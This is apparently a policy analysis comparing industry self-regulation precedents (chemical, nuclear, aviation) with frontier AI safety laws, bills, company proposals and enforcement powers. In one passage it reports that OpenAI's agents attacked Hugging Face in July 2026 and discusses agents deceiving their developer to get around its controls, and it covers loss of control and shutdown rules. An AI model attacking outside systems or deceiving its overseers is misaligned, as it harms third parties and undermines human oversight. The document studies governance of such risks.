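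Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants between 1996 and 2010. To remove trends that affected both groups, they compared the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change in non-members' emissions over the same years. They found that certification had, on average, no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities and found no statistically discernible average effect on accidents.

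This may be because the auditors certified only that a company had a management system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. They did not require any particular level of emissions, so a company with modest goals and good paperwork could pass. The Illinois audit of AI developers has a similar weakness.

Other explanations are possible. By 2002, government rules covered 75% of the activities in the original programme, up from 13% in 1988, so the auditors may have had little left to add. An early draft of Li and colleagues' study also suggests that companies follow safety requirements out of self-interest, with or without an auditor.

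### Other environmental programmes

Evidence from other voluntary programmes is mixed. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's 2013 draft reviews much of it.

| Programme | What it asked of companies | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| 33/50 | To cut releases of certain toxic chemicals, at the request of the US Environmental Protection Agency | Some studies found significant cuts, others none |
| Sustainable Slopes | To follow environmental principles at ski resorts | Participants did no better than other resorts |
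| ISO 14001 | To run an environmental management system that outsiders certify | Two of the most careful studies found larger cuts at certified facilities, while another found no link with emissions |

The dispute over 33/50 is partly about trends. According to Innes and Sam (2008), a 1999 study credited the programme with significant reductions, but Vidovic and Khanna argued in 2007 that the effect disappears after accounting for changes over time. Vidovic and Khanna's draft therefore reviews a dispute in which they have taken a side.

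The ISO 14001 results are harder to reconcile with those from Responsible Care, because the chemical association modelled its certification on that standard. One difference is that facilities choose whether to seek ISO 14001 certification, while the association required all its members to be certified. Some of the apparent benefit of ISO 14001 may come from the kind of company that volunteers for it, although researchers tried to allow for this.

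Governments can also pressure companies to join a voluntary programme. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe how regulators in Japan and Europe do this by threatening stricter rules. In Mexico, a company certified as clean can delay inspections and possible fines.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

The best case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police safety at their own plants. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that every US utility with a nuclear plant is now a member.

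INPO's inspections are far more demanding than a self-assessment. INPO visits each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years for five to six weeks, according to the Oil & Gas Journal. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), told Camacho that the process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". James Ellis, a former head of INPO, attributes its success partly to peer evaluators, numerical grades and debriefings for chief executives. The grades are confidential, which probably makes inspectors more candid, but other utilities' executives still put pressure on a poor performer.

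Companies don't normally help rivals run their plants better, but nuclear utilities did so through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Each had an interest in the others' safety because they expected that one serious accident anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power everywhere. The main study of INPO, Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this shared risk.

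The law also gives nuclear operators a financial interest in one another's safety. According to Aashish Reddy's newsletter, the Price-Anderson Act requires operators to buy as much private insurance as is available. If a major accident costs more than this insurance covers, every operator has to contribute. Insurers also consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge.

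The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has no power to close a reactor, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. According to King and Lenox, INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Rees calls the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A utility that ignored its peers could expect the NRC to intervene.

Rees judged INPO highly successful, and Wolak and Taylor, who compare risk regulation in nuclear power and finance, credit its monitoring and incentives. Camacho cites research from 1998 that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But INPO's effect is hard to isolate, because every utility belongs, which leaves no non-members for comparison, and because the government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. INPO is a persuasive case study, but the evidence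 for its success is weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care, which comes from thousands of plants.

INPO may also be losing some of its advantages. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors was in INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit to rules that INPO had developed for large reactors. Nieh has justified plans for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Fewer inspections could weaken that culture if it depends partly on the NRC.

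After the 2010 spill, the presidential National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill considered the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model for offshore drilling. In its report's chapter *Changing Business as Usual*, it concluded that the industry wouldn't reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, but that oversight alone couldn't reduce them as far as possible. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* lists some obstacles to copying INPO. Only 26 utilities owned American reactors, while the oil industry had many more companies, more varied technology and more trade secrets.

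### The Boeing 737 MAX

Binding rules can fail too, especially if the regulator relies on the company to check itself. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft in 2017, as the law required before any airline could fly it.

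The FAA had delegated much of the 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, as the law allowed, so Boeing employees checked parts of the design on the agency's behalf. During development, Boeing made the plane's MCAS flight-control software considerably more powerful, but the FAA officials who decided how much training pilots needed didn't know this. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials, and agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation.

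Competition played a part. Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient rival, and Boeing wanted airlines to be able to switch to the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots needed that training.

On paper, aircraft certification scores 2 for obligation and 2 for sanction. Outside checking was weaker, because the FAA could demand evidence but often depended on what Boeing chose to tell it. The NRC also delegates some of its work, leaving parts of operator training to INPO. But INPO's evaluators include people from other utilities, which would suffer if a plant had an accident, while Boeing's checkers worked for the company that wanted the certificate.

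The law still gave the government powers that a voluntary scheme would have lacked. The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months, and Congress tightened the certification rules in 2020.

### Whether AI developers meet the conditions

Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* summarizes Andrew King's later research, which suggests that effective schemes have outside pressure on members, impartial checks and a way to revise their rules. The nuclear case adds several more conditions. Nuclear power and chemicals differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which conditions are essential, but frontier AI developers fully meet very few of them.

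| Condition | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Few companies, all taking part | Yes | Partly: there are few, but not all join each scheme |
| Weak competition between members | Yes | No |
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes | Partly |
| Impartial and expert inspection | Yes | Only beginning |
| A way to revise the rules together | Yes | Yes, through industry forums |
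| Insurance or liability that rewards safety | Yes | Mostly no |
| A regulator that can stop operations | Yes | Partly |

Competition is the clearest difference. Government regulation limited competition between utilities, so a plant manager could share a safety improvement without losing customers. RAND studied seven security compliance frameworks from American industries such as nuclear power and health care, and thinks competitive pressure raises doubts about whether self-regulation is enough for frontier AI.

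AI developers share some exposure to one another's accidents, because a catastrophe involving one company's model could bring strict rules for all of them. But a smaller failure might help that company's rivals. A business that loses confidence in one chatbot can switch to another within days, whereas few households could change their electricity supplier after Three Mile Island. AI companies therefore have more reason to police one another to prevent catastrophes than to prevent ordinary failures.

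Inspection could improve fairly quickly. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised would resemble INPO's inspectors if they had lasting access and could compare several companies. The Joint Commitment's evaluators, whom each company picks itself, are less like INPO's inspectors.

Inspectors also need something to measure. King and Lenox could expose the weakness of Responsible Care only because the law made companies report their emissions. They warned that such a study would be almost impossible in many industries. Incident reports under SB 53 may eventually provide some comparable data on AI, but a company can have a clean record for years while taking a large risk.

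*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes copying the nuclear industry's approach to insurance. Developers of frontier models would have to pay for catastrophic harm up to a limit, even if they hadn't been negligent, and carry insurance for it. A pool like the one under the Price-Anderson Act would also give each developer a reason to worry about the others' precautions. Both would require legislation, so companies couldn't adopt this part of the nuclear model on their own.

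Companies also can't create a regulator by themselves. The US government used export controls to suspend an Anthropic model in June 2026, but AI developers, unlike nuclear utilities, don't need a licence to operate. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, which draws on aviation and nuclear power, is more hopeful about using companies' expertise, though it also makes recommendations for national regulators.

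*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* recommends supervised self-regulation, the system that American stock exchanges use, in which an industry body polices its members under a government agency. Companies would fund the body, so it could pay its staff market wages. The proposal concedes that the industry might capture such a body, but argues that any regulator faces that danger. The 737 MAX case supports that argument, since the FAA was a public agency with full legal authority.

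## Safety requirements that recur across proposals

The AI laws and proposals of the past few years have begun to include the same safety requirements. Frontier AI still has no standards as settled as those that nuclear and aviation inspectors use, which took decades to develop. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, compares nine texts as they stood in June 2026. Six are bills from American states, three of which are now law. The others are the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic's Frontier Model Transparency Framework. CSIS chose Anthropic's text over other companies' because Anthropic wrote it as a recommendation to legislators.

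The table adds the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925; LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), which appeared a month after the CSIS analysis ended. All ten texts call for a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation, so the columns show only what varies.

| Instrument | Main threshold | Security of model weights | Incident report due | Whistleblower protection | Outside audit or evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
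| SB 1047, California (vetoed) | 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing | Yes | 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| SB 53, California (law) | 10^26 FLOP; most duties above $500 million revenue | Yes | 15 days | Yes | Only disclosure of any use |
| RAISE Act, New York (law) | Same as SB 53 | Yes | 72 hours | No | Only disclosure of any use |
| SB 315, Illinois (law) | Same as SB 53 | Yes | 72 hours | Yes | Annual audit from 2028 |
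| S. 2630, Massachusetts (bill) | Same as SB 53 | Yes | 15 days | Yes | Only disclosure of any use |
| H.B. 4668, Michigan (bill) | $5 million on one model and $100 million in a year | Yes | Developer decides | Yes | Yes |
| EU code of practice | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by officials | Yes | 2 to 15 days | Yes | Yes, with exceptions |
| Seoul commitments | Companies that signed | Yes | None set | No | Not required |
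| Anthropic's proposal | Largest developers | No | None set | Yes | Not required |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | 10^26 FLOP; most duties depend on revenue and spending | Yes | 72 hours | No | Annual audit, plus licensed assessors for the largest |

Most of these entries follow CSIS, but CSIS lists a 15-day reporting deadline for Illinois. The deadline is 72 hours in both the Illinois General Assembly's text and *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), Illinois Senate Republicans' summary of the signed law.

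### What all the texts require

CSIS counts four measures that all nine texts share: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. These overlap a lot because the assessments and mitigations are mostly things the framework has to describe. It would be nearly as accurate to count them as a single measure, under which a developer should write down how it handles severe risks, follow the plan and publish it.

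The Illinois framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, how it responds to incidents, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The Act lets the developer decide what to write on each topic. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that this duty starts in January 2028, a year after the Act takes effect. The FRONTIER Act would give officials some control over what frameworks contain, because a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for them. In Europe, the code of practice gives detail on four broad duties that the AI Act places on developers of the most capable models: to evaluate the models, to assess and mitigate risks, to report incidents and to maintain cybersecurity.

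Developers can usually publish a redacted or summarized framework. The FRONTIER Act would also make them send the unredacted version to the Under Secretary, who could judge whether a redaction hid something embarrassing. Developers would also have to publish a report on each new model by the day they release it. They could postpone publication if, for security reasons, they offered the model only to customers bound by confidentiality, as long as they sent the report to the Under Secretary immediately. Anthropic's release of its Mythos model to a limited group of vetted organisations in April 2026 might have qualified for this exception.

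The developer assesses risk by choosing thresholds of dangerous capability and testing whether a model has reached them. The American texts differ mainly on models in internal use, which matter because a company may rely on a model for months before the public hears of it. California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act all call for a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. A developer in California can set a different reasonable schedule, but under the FRONTIER Act the Under Secretary would have to agree to it.

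Mitigation is the vaguest of the four requirements. An Illinois developer must explain how it reviews whether its mitigations are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively, but the Act doesn't define "adequate". A developer could find a serious risk, reduce it slightly, and still comply if its own framework allowed that.

### Measures that most of the texts share

Every text except Anthropic's includes security measures for model weights, and CSIS finds Anthropic's omission surprising. None of the American texts that have become law sets a level of security, such as the ability to resist a foreign intelligence service. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act limit the requirement to weights the developer hasn't published, since anyone can download published weights.

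Incident reports have the widest range of deadlines. SB 53, the RAISE Act, the Illinois Act, the Massachusetts bill and the FRONTIER Act all shorten their normal deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU code has four deadlines:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
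- fifteen days for other harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The definition of an incident probably matters more than the reporting deadline. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both set a 72-hour reporting deadline, but Illinois counts the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The FRONTIER Act has no such condition, so a developer would have to report a theft even if nobody had yet used the stolen model to hurt people.

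OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 but aren't known to have injured anyone. Had the Illinois Act been in force, OpenAI might have had to report the attack only if the agents had also deceived the company to get around its controls, which the Act treats as a separate kind of incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, the attack would probably have counted as a loss of control, though the bill doesn't define that term.

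Whistleblower protection prohibits developers from punishing employees who report dangers or violations. Illinois protects employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents, while other staff fall under the state's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. SB 1047 would have covered contractors as well. The EU code addresses whistleblowing only briefly because a separate EU directive already protects whistleblowers.

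CSIS describes whistleblower protection as cheap and effective, but New York's legislators removed it from the RAISE Act. At the federal level, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, had a section against retaliation, but the FRONTIER Act omits it. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as part of that broader package, so the protection could return in another part.

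Most of the texts also require developers to keep records, generally for as long as a model is in use plus five years, though the EU requires ten years. Most call for a review of the framework at least once a year.

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, a developer in California must publish any change to its framework within 30 days. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act set the same deadline for significant changes and also require a justification. A company could still drop a promise to pause, as several have done, but it would have to explain the decision publicly.

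CSIS doesn't list registration among the common measures, though it was the most frequent binding requirement in the Future of Life Institute's 2023 scorecard. Illinois will require a weaker form of it from 2027, when large developers must file their names, offices, main owners and contacts with the state. The FRONTIER Act would create a similar federal register. Because these registers record developers rather than individual systems, a regulator couldn't use them to learn that a company was about to train a much more powerful model.

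### Which developers and dangers are covered

Most American texts set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold of 10^25. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI had identified three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between the two thresholds. By Epoch's count, the European threshold therefore covers about six times as many models. Companies often keep their training computation secret, so the true numbers are probably higher.

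Financial thresholds narrow the American rules further. SB 53 and the Illinois Act reserve most duties for developers with over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports the same figure for the June federal draft. The FRONTIER Act replaced that figure with two tests, revenue and spending on AI development, both covering the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion, while a "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion.

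Three hypothetical developers, all selling in Europe and the United States, show the effect.

| Developer | SB 53 and Illinois: "large" | FRONTIER Act: "large" | EU: strictest duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model, $60 million in yearly revenue, and $2 billion spent on AI in three years | No | Yes | Yes |
| Software company with a 2 × 10^26 FLOP model, $800 million in yearly revenue, and $700 million spent on AI in three years | Yes | No | Yes |
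| Efficient laboratory with a 5 × 10^25 FLOP model | No | No | Yes |

All three texts require a published framework, but if the federal bill replaced the state laws, the requirement would switch from one company to the other between the start-up and the software company. Spending is probably a better guide to danger than revenue, because a company can build a powerful model long before it has many customers.

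When he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom argued that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered. European officials can designate such a model for regulation even if it falls below their threshold. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could raise the computing and financial thresholds but not lower them, so Congress would have to amend the law if better methods made small models dangerous.

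The proposals also differ in the dangers they cover. All the state bills cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, serious crimes, and cyberattacks that a model carries out with little human control. SB 53 added loss of control over a model, and Illinois, Massachusetts and New York followed. The FRONTIER Act also covers help with building a cyber weapon. Under the Illinois definition, a model that helped a human hacker build such a weapon might not pose a catastrophic risk, because the hacker would be supervising the attack. The EU code goes beyond all of these to include large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

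American legislators have mostly adopted SB 53's definition of a catastrophe, which sets a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Earlier bills set the threshold at 100 deaths. In the EU, harm to one person can qualify as a serious incident. The two terms serve somewhat different purposes, but a developer operating in both places has to prepare for many more kinds of harm in Europe.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

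The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives each tier of developer all the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid knowingly false statements in model reports |
| Large | Publish and follow a safety framework, have an annual audit, report on internal risks, and register |
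| Very large | Hire a licensed independent verification organisation for continuous assessment, with reports at least every six months |

As with the Illinois audit, a company with a weak plan can pass the annual audit. Licensed assessors are meant to fix this for the biggest companies by judging whether the plan itself is adequate. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports this design in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. He praises it for staying flexible as AI changes, since Congress wouldn't have to write technical standards into law.

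The assessors would judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A model with expected benefits of $30 billion would pass if the chance of catastrophe were below 3%, while one with expected benefits of $100 billion would pass at any chance below 10%. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, don't let a reactor run a higher risk of meltdown just because it sells more electricity. The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count, and most people exposed to the risk might receive little of the gain.

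If the assessors find a framework inadequate, they recommend corrections, and the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The bill doesn't directly require the developer to carry out the corrections, though the Under Secretary's regulations could. The assessors must also refer any imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model.

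The assessors would have some reason to be strict, because they could lose their licence if a model they had verified was inadequately protected. But the bill would make them immune from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. That immunity may be necessary for anyone to take the job, since a small firm could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster.

Any of this might take a long time to happen. The biggest developers would have up to a year to hire an assessor after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for clients. If no organisation qualified, the duty to hire one would never begin. The position of Under Secretary rests on one line in the bill's definitions, and a post on the forum LessWrong is titled *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

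### What five AI companies want

By late 2026, the large AI companies had mostly stopped arguing about whether developers should publish frameworks. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five companies. Microsoft's dates from 2023, so it may no longer fully reflect the company's position.

| Company | Government control over releases | Outside checks | Disclosure and reporting |
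|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency tests models and can block dangerous ones | Independent assessors, possibly assigned at random | Extensive transparency, whistleblower protection, and 15 days to report stolen weights |
| OpenAI | A federal centre tests models; no position on whether it could block them | Independent audits in every state law | Public frameworks, incident reports and whistleblower protection |
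| Google | Developers certify their own models to a new body that industry funds and government supervises | Annual audits by established firms, at first of whether a company followed its own process | Rules that address a broader set of risks |
| Microsoft | Licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train them | Testing as part of licensing | Annual transparency reports and advance notice of large training runs |
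| Meta | No review before release; companies share partly trained models and lend staff to the government | Not mentioned | Cooperation with law enforcement on security incidents |

The companies disagree most about who can stop a release. Anthropic would give that power to the government, while Meta argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. Google's proposed body would work similarly to the supervised self-regulation of stock exchanges, but developers would certify themselves.

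These are negotiating positions, and a company may support a rule because it expects to comply more easily than its rivals. Still, Anthropic asks for more in its statement than any of the three state laws requires, which would be odd if the company only wanted to keep regulation light.

### The disputed requirements

Third-party audits have had the most erratic history. New York legislators included them in the first version of the RAISE Act but removed them after fierce opposition. California legislators added them to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed them before the final vote. Less than a year later, the Illinois legislature passed an audit requirement.

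One possible reason is that the word covers different things. Testing a model for dangerous abilities could produce results that delay its release, while a compliance audit mostly checks whether the company did what it said it would. Illinois requires a compliance audit, and Google's proposal would start with one. The EU code requires outside evaluation of the model itself, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators. Companies complained that this went beyond the AI Act. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who helped write the code, replied that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

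Illinois and Michigan put legal duties on auditors too, which CSIS says might deter the small research groups that do much of the independent testing today.

**Approval before release** has had support from some AI companies. OpenAI advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, and Anthropic now supports a power to block their release. None of the three state laws includes either measure. An early version of the RAISE Act would have stopped developers from releasing high-risk models in New York, but legislators removed that provision. CSIS thinks such rules keep being dropped because of companies' opposition and fear of excessive burdens.

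The Trump administration briefly came close to a federal version after Anthropic restricted Mythos. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order to have models released "after they've been proven safe", but the order President Trump signed in June made the review voluntary. CSIS credits Anthropic with acting consistently with its Seoul promise when it held Mythos back, but points out that another company might have chosen differently and nobody could have overruled it.

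**Shutdown capability** is a developer's ability to switch off every copy of a model it controls. It was among the most controversial parts of SB 1047, and the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York leave it out. A developer that publishes its weights can't recall copies others have downloaded, so a strict version of the rule could amount to a ban on open models. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would revive the requirement at the federal level and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

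The FRONTIER Act would authorize suspension orders without imposing the technical requirement. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and then for renewable 90-day periods on a full finding. Federal officials could not use other powers to restrict a frontier model for that reason.

**Liability** has support from members of both parties. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, one from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and the other from Lori Trahan. The Illinois Act, by contrast, gives nobody a private right to sue over violations, though it doesn't affect existing rights to sue under other laws. Supporters want companies to pay for the damage they cause. Opponents usually object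 that courts would reach inconsistent decisions about a technology they don't understand, and that small developers couldn't survive the legal costs.

None of the three state laws sets a **numerical risk limit**, and neither does the FRONTIER Act. The 50-death threshold defines how bad an event must be to count as catastrophic, not how likely it may be. A developer could estimate a 1-in-1,000 or a 1-in-10 chance of such an event and still comply with the Illinois Act, as long as its framework permitted that. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute wanted regulators to set a limit. But without a reliable way to calculate the probability, a company could choose whichever method gave a low number.

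**Compute limits** have the least support among the companies and legislators whose texts CSIS compared. Those texts use computation only to decide who is covered. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and PauseAI want limits because they think large training runs could produce systems that nobody can control. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill that would have a similar effect by pausing advanced AI development until a federal safety agency exists. Anthropic has suggested a treaty with China to slow the rate at which AI systems improve their own successors. The treaty would be modelled on SALT, the Cold War talks that limited American and Soviet missiles. Meta's argument against even a short delay would apply to all of these proposals.

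### Why the texts agree

If nine texts share the same core because lawyers copied them from one template, they count as one opinion in its favor, not nine. Suppose each drafter had a 50% chance of including a useless requirement. All nine would include it about once in 500 times if they worked independently, but half the time if eight copied the first.

The state laws are much closer to copies. The Illinois Senate Republicans describe their state's law as modelled on California's and New York's, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* finds that the three laws have nearly identical definitions and requirements. Senator Scott Wiener was the main sponsor of both SB 1047 and SB 53, two of CSIS's nine texts.

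Some of the same people also worked on both the California and EU proposals. Bengio supported SB 1047, then chaired the group that wrote the EU code's measures on technical risk. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University vice-chaired another of the code's groups and helped write the report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. CSIS adds that many of the same advocacy groups took part, some with money from the same donors. An analysis in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* names Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the source of SB 53.

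Companies were involved throughout. Anthropic wrote one of the nine texts to influence the others, and firms helped shape the Seoul commitments before signing them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) records that OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in the same week that the June draft appeared and Sam Altman met congressional leaders. According to the IAPP's *A View From DC*, it was probably no coincidence that the draft, with its expanded audits, came so soon after the Illinois legislature passed its bill.

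Legislators ought to consult experts, and they can reasonably copy a neighbour's law, which saves companies from having to follow several different ones. A requirement that is popular with industry can still be useful. Companies in many dangerous industries assess their risks and write down how they will manage them, and a good AI law would normally require this too.

But the way these texts developed favours whatever companies will accept. Early drafts repeatedly included stricter provisions that were later dropped, and the later bills moved towards SB 53 once California had passed it. CSIS calls the shared measures a "minimum common denominator". A survey of only the final texts would show wide agreement on publishing a framework, but might not show how many legislators had wanted audits or a ban on releasing dangerous models.

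The requirements companies accept can also change quickly. In late 2025, audits seemed to have failed as an idea after what happened to them in California and New York. A year later, Illinois law required them, and a bipartisan federal bill and policy statements from OpenAI and Google included them. A count of recurring requirements therefore reflects where negotiations stood on the date it was made.

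Companies that already follow the shared measures provide better evidence of whether those measures are enough. Most leading developers publish frameworks and assess their models, yet a rating by the organisation SaferAI, cited by CSIS, gave the best of them only 34% for risk management maturity. SaferAI's standard may be too demanding, but the 2026 International AI Safety Report also found that skilled attackers can often get around current safeguards. If both are even roughly right, a law requiring only the four shared measures would mostly require the leading companies to continue their current practices.

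## How current rules are enforced, scored side by side

A law that only requires companies to continue what they already do can still matter if it makes stopping expensive. That cost depends on who can enforce the law, what they can find out and how much they can fine. The two tables below compare seven instruments on these points as they stood in December 2026.

| Instrument | Who can enforce it | What outsiders can inspect | Maximum penalty |
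|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models, with its code of practice | European Commission, through its AI Office | Documents and the model itself, including source code | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53, California | State Attorney General | Published documents, incident reports and summaries of internal risk | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, New York | State Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services supervises | Published documents and incident reports | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
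| SB 315, Illinois | State Attorney General | The same, plus a redacted audit report; the auditor sees more | Civil penalty |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in; Secretary of Commerce for emergency orders | Audit reports and, for the biggest developers, unredacted assessments | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order |
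| Joint Commitment | Nobody | What the company shows its chosen evaluator | None |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | What Anthropic publishes or shows its reviewers | None |

| Instrument | When it applies | Who is exempt |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025 and fines since August 2026; older models have until August 2027 | From the strictest duties, models below 10^25 FLOP that officials have not designated |
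| SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | From most duties, developers with revenue of $500 million or less |
| RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | The same developers, and universities doing academic research |
| SB 315 | From January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | The same developers, from most duties |
| FRONTIER Act | Not enacted; most duties would start a year after enactment | From the heavier duties, developers with low revenue or low AI spending |
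| Joint Commitment | Since 29 September 2026 | Every company that did not sign |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Version 3.0 since 24 February 2026 | Every other company |

Only the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 bound any developer in December 2026. New York's and Illinois's laws were weeks from taking effect, and the federal bill had not become law.

The European Commission has the widest powers of the enforcers compared here. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint experts to test it, and order a developer to restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a developer for refusing access or sending misleading information.

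California's Attorney General has much weaker enforcement powers. SB 53 gives nobody a routine right to inspect developers, though the Attorney General can subpoena documents under general powers once an investigation is under way. The law's penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law but owe nothing under the penalty section.

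The federal bill would close this gap by letting the government fine any frontier developer that breaks its transparency or reporting rules, even one with no revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, puts the top tier at roughly five companies.

The bill is less clear about what officials could read. One provision gives the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the annual audit report on request, but only with the developer's redactions. Another requires a developer that redacts anything it publishes to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. The second provision seems to cover audit reports too, which would make the first redundant. The House text plainly gives officials the unredacted version of the licensed assessors' reports on the biggest developers, along with the supporting material.

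### Voluntary texts with legal effects

Several of these instruments mix voluntary and binding parts, so it isn't enough to ask whether the text as a whole is law.

A developer that signs the EU's code of practice can use it as evidence that it complies with the Act. One that doesn't sign has to show the Commission some other adequate way of complying. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The main benefit of signing is predictability, since a signatory knows in advance what the Commission will look for. The Commission also takes commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

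Breaking the code is not itself an offence. If a signatory skipped an outside evaluation the code calls for, the Commission would have to argue that the company had failed in its duty under the Act to assess or mitigate a serious risk. The company could reply that it had assessed the risk another way.

SB 53 imposes a legal duty, but the developer writes the framework that sets out its commitments. The state can therefore penalize a broken commitment only if the developer included it in that framework.

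Companies can also put the promises they want to be flexible about in a separate document. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. This isn't improper, and it lets the voluntary policy go further than the law. But California's Attorney General can enforce the compliance framework and probably can't enforce a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

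The third mixture involves the Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) power over deceptive claims. The FTC has long treated broken privacy policies as deception, and in principle it could do the same with the Joint Commitment or a company's safety policy. It would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. That is fairly easy for a promise like "we don't sell your data" but harder for one about a board committee, which few people consider when they choose a chatbot.

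The FTC usually can't get a civil penalty for a first deceptive statement. It normally obtains an order against the company, and breaching that order can cost about $53,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing breach counted as a separate violation. Facebook accepted an order over its privacy promises in 2012 and paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking it, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year. The penalty came seven years after the order, while frontier AI developers replace their models several times a year.

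### A developer that weakens its own text

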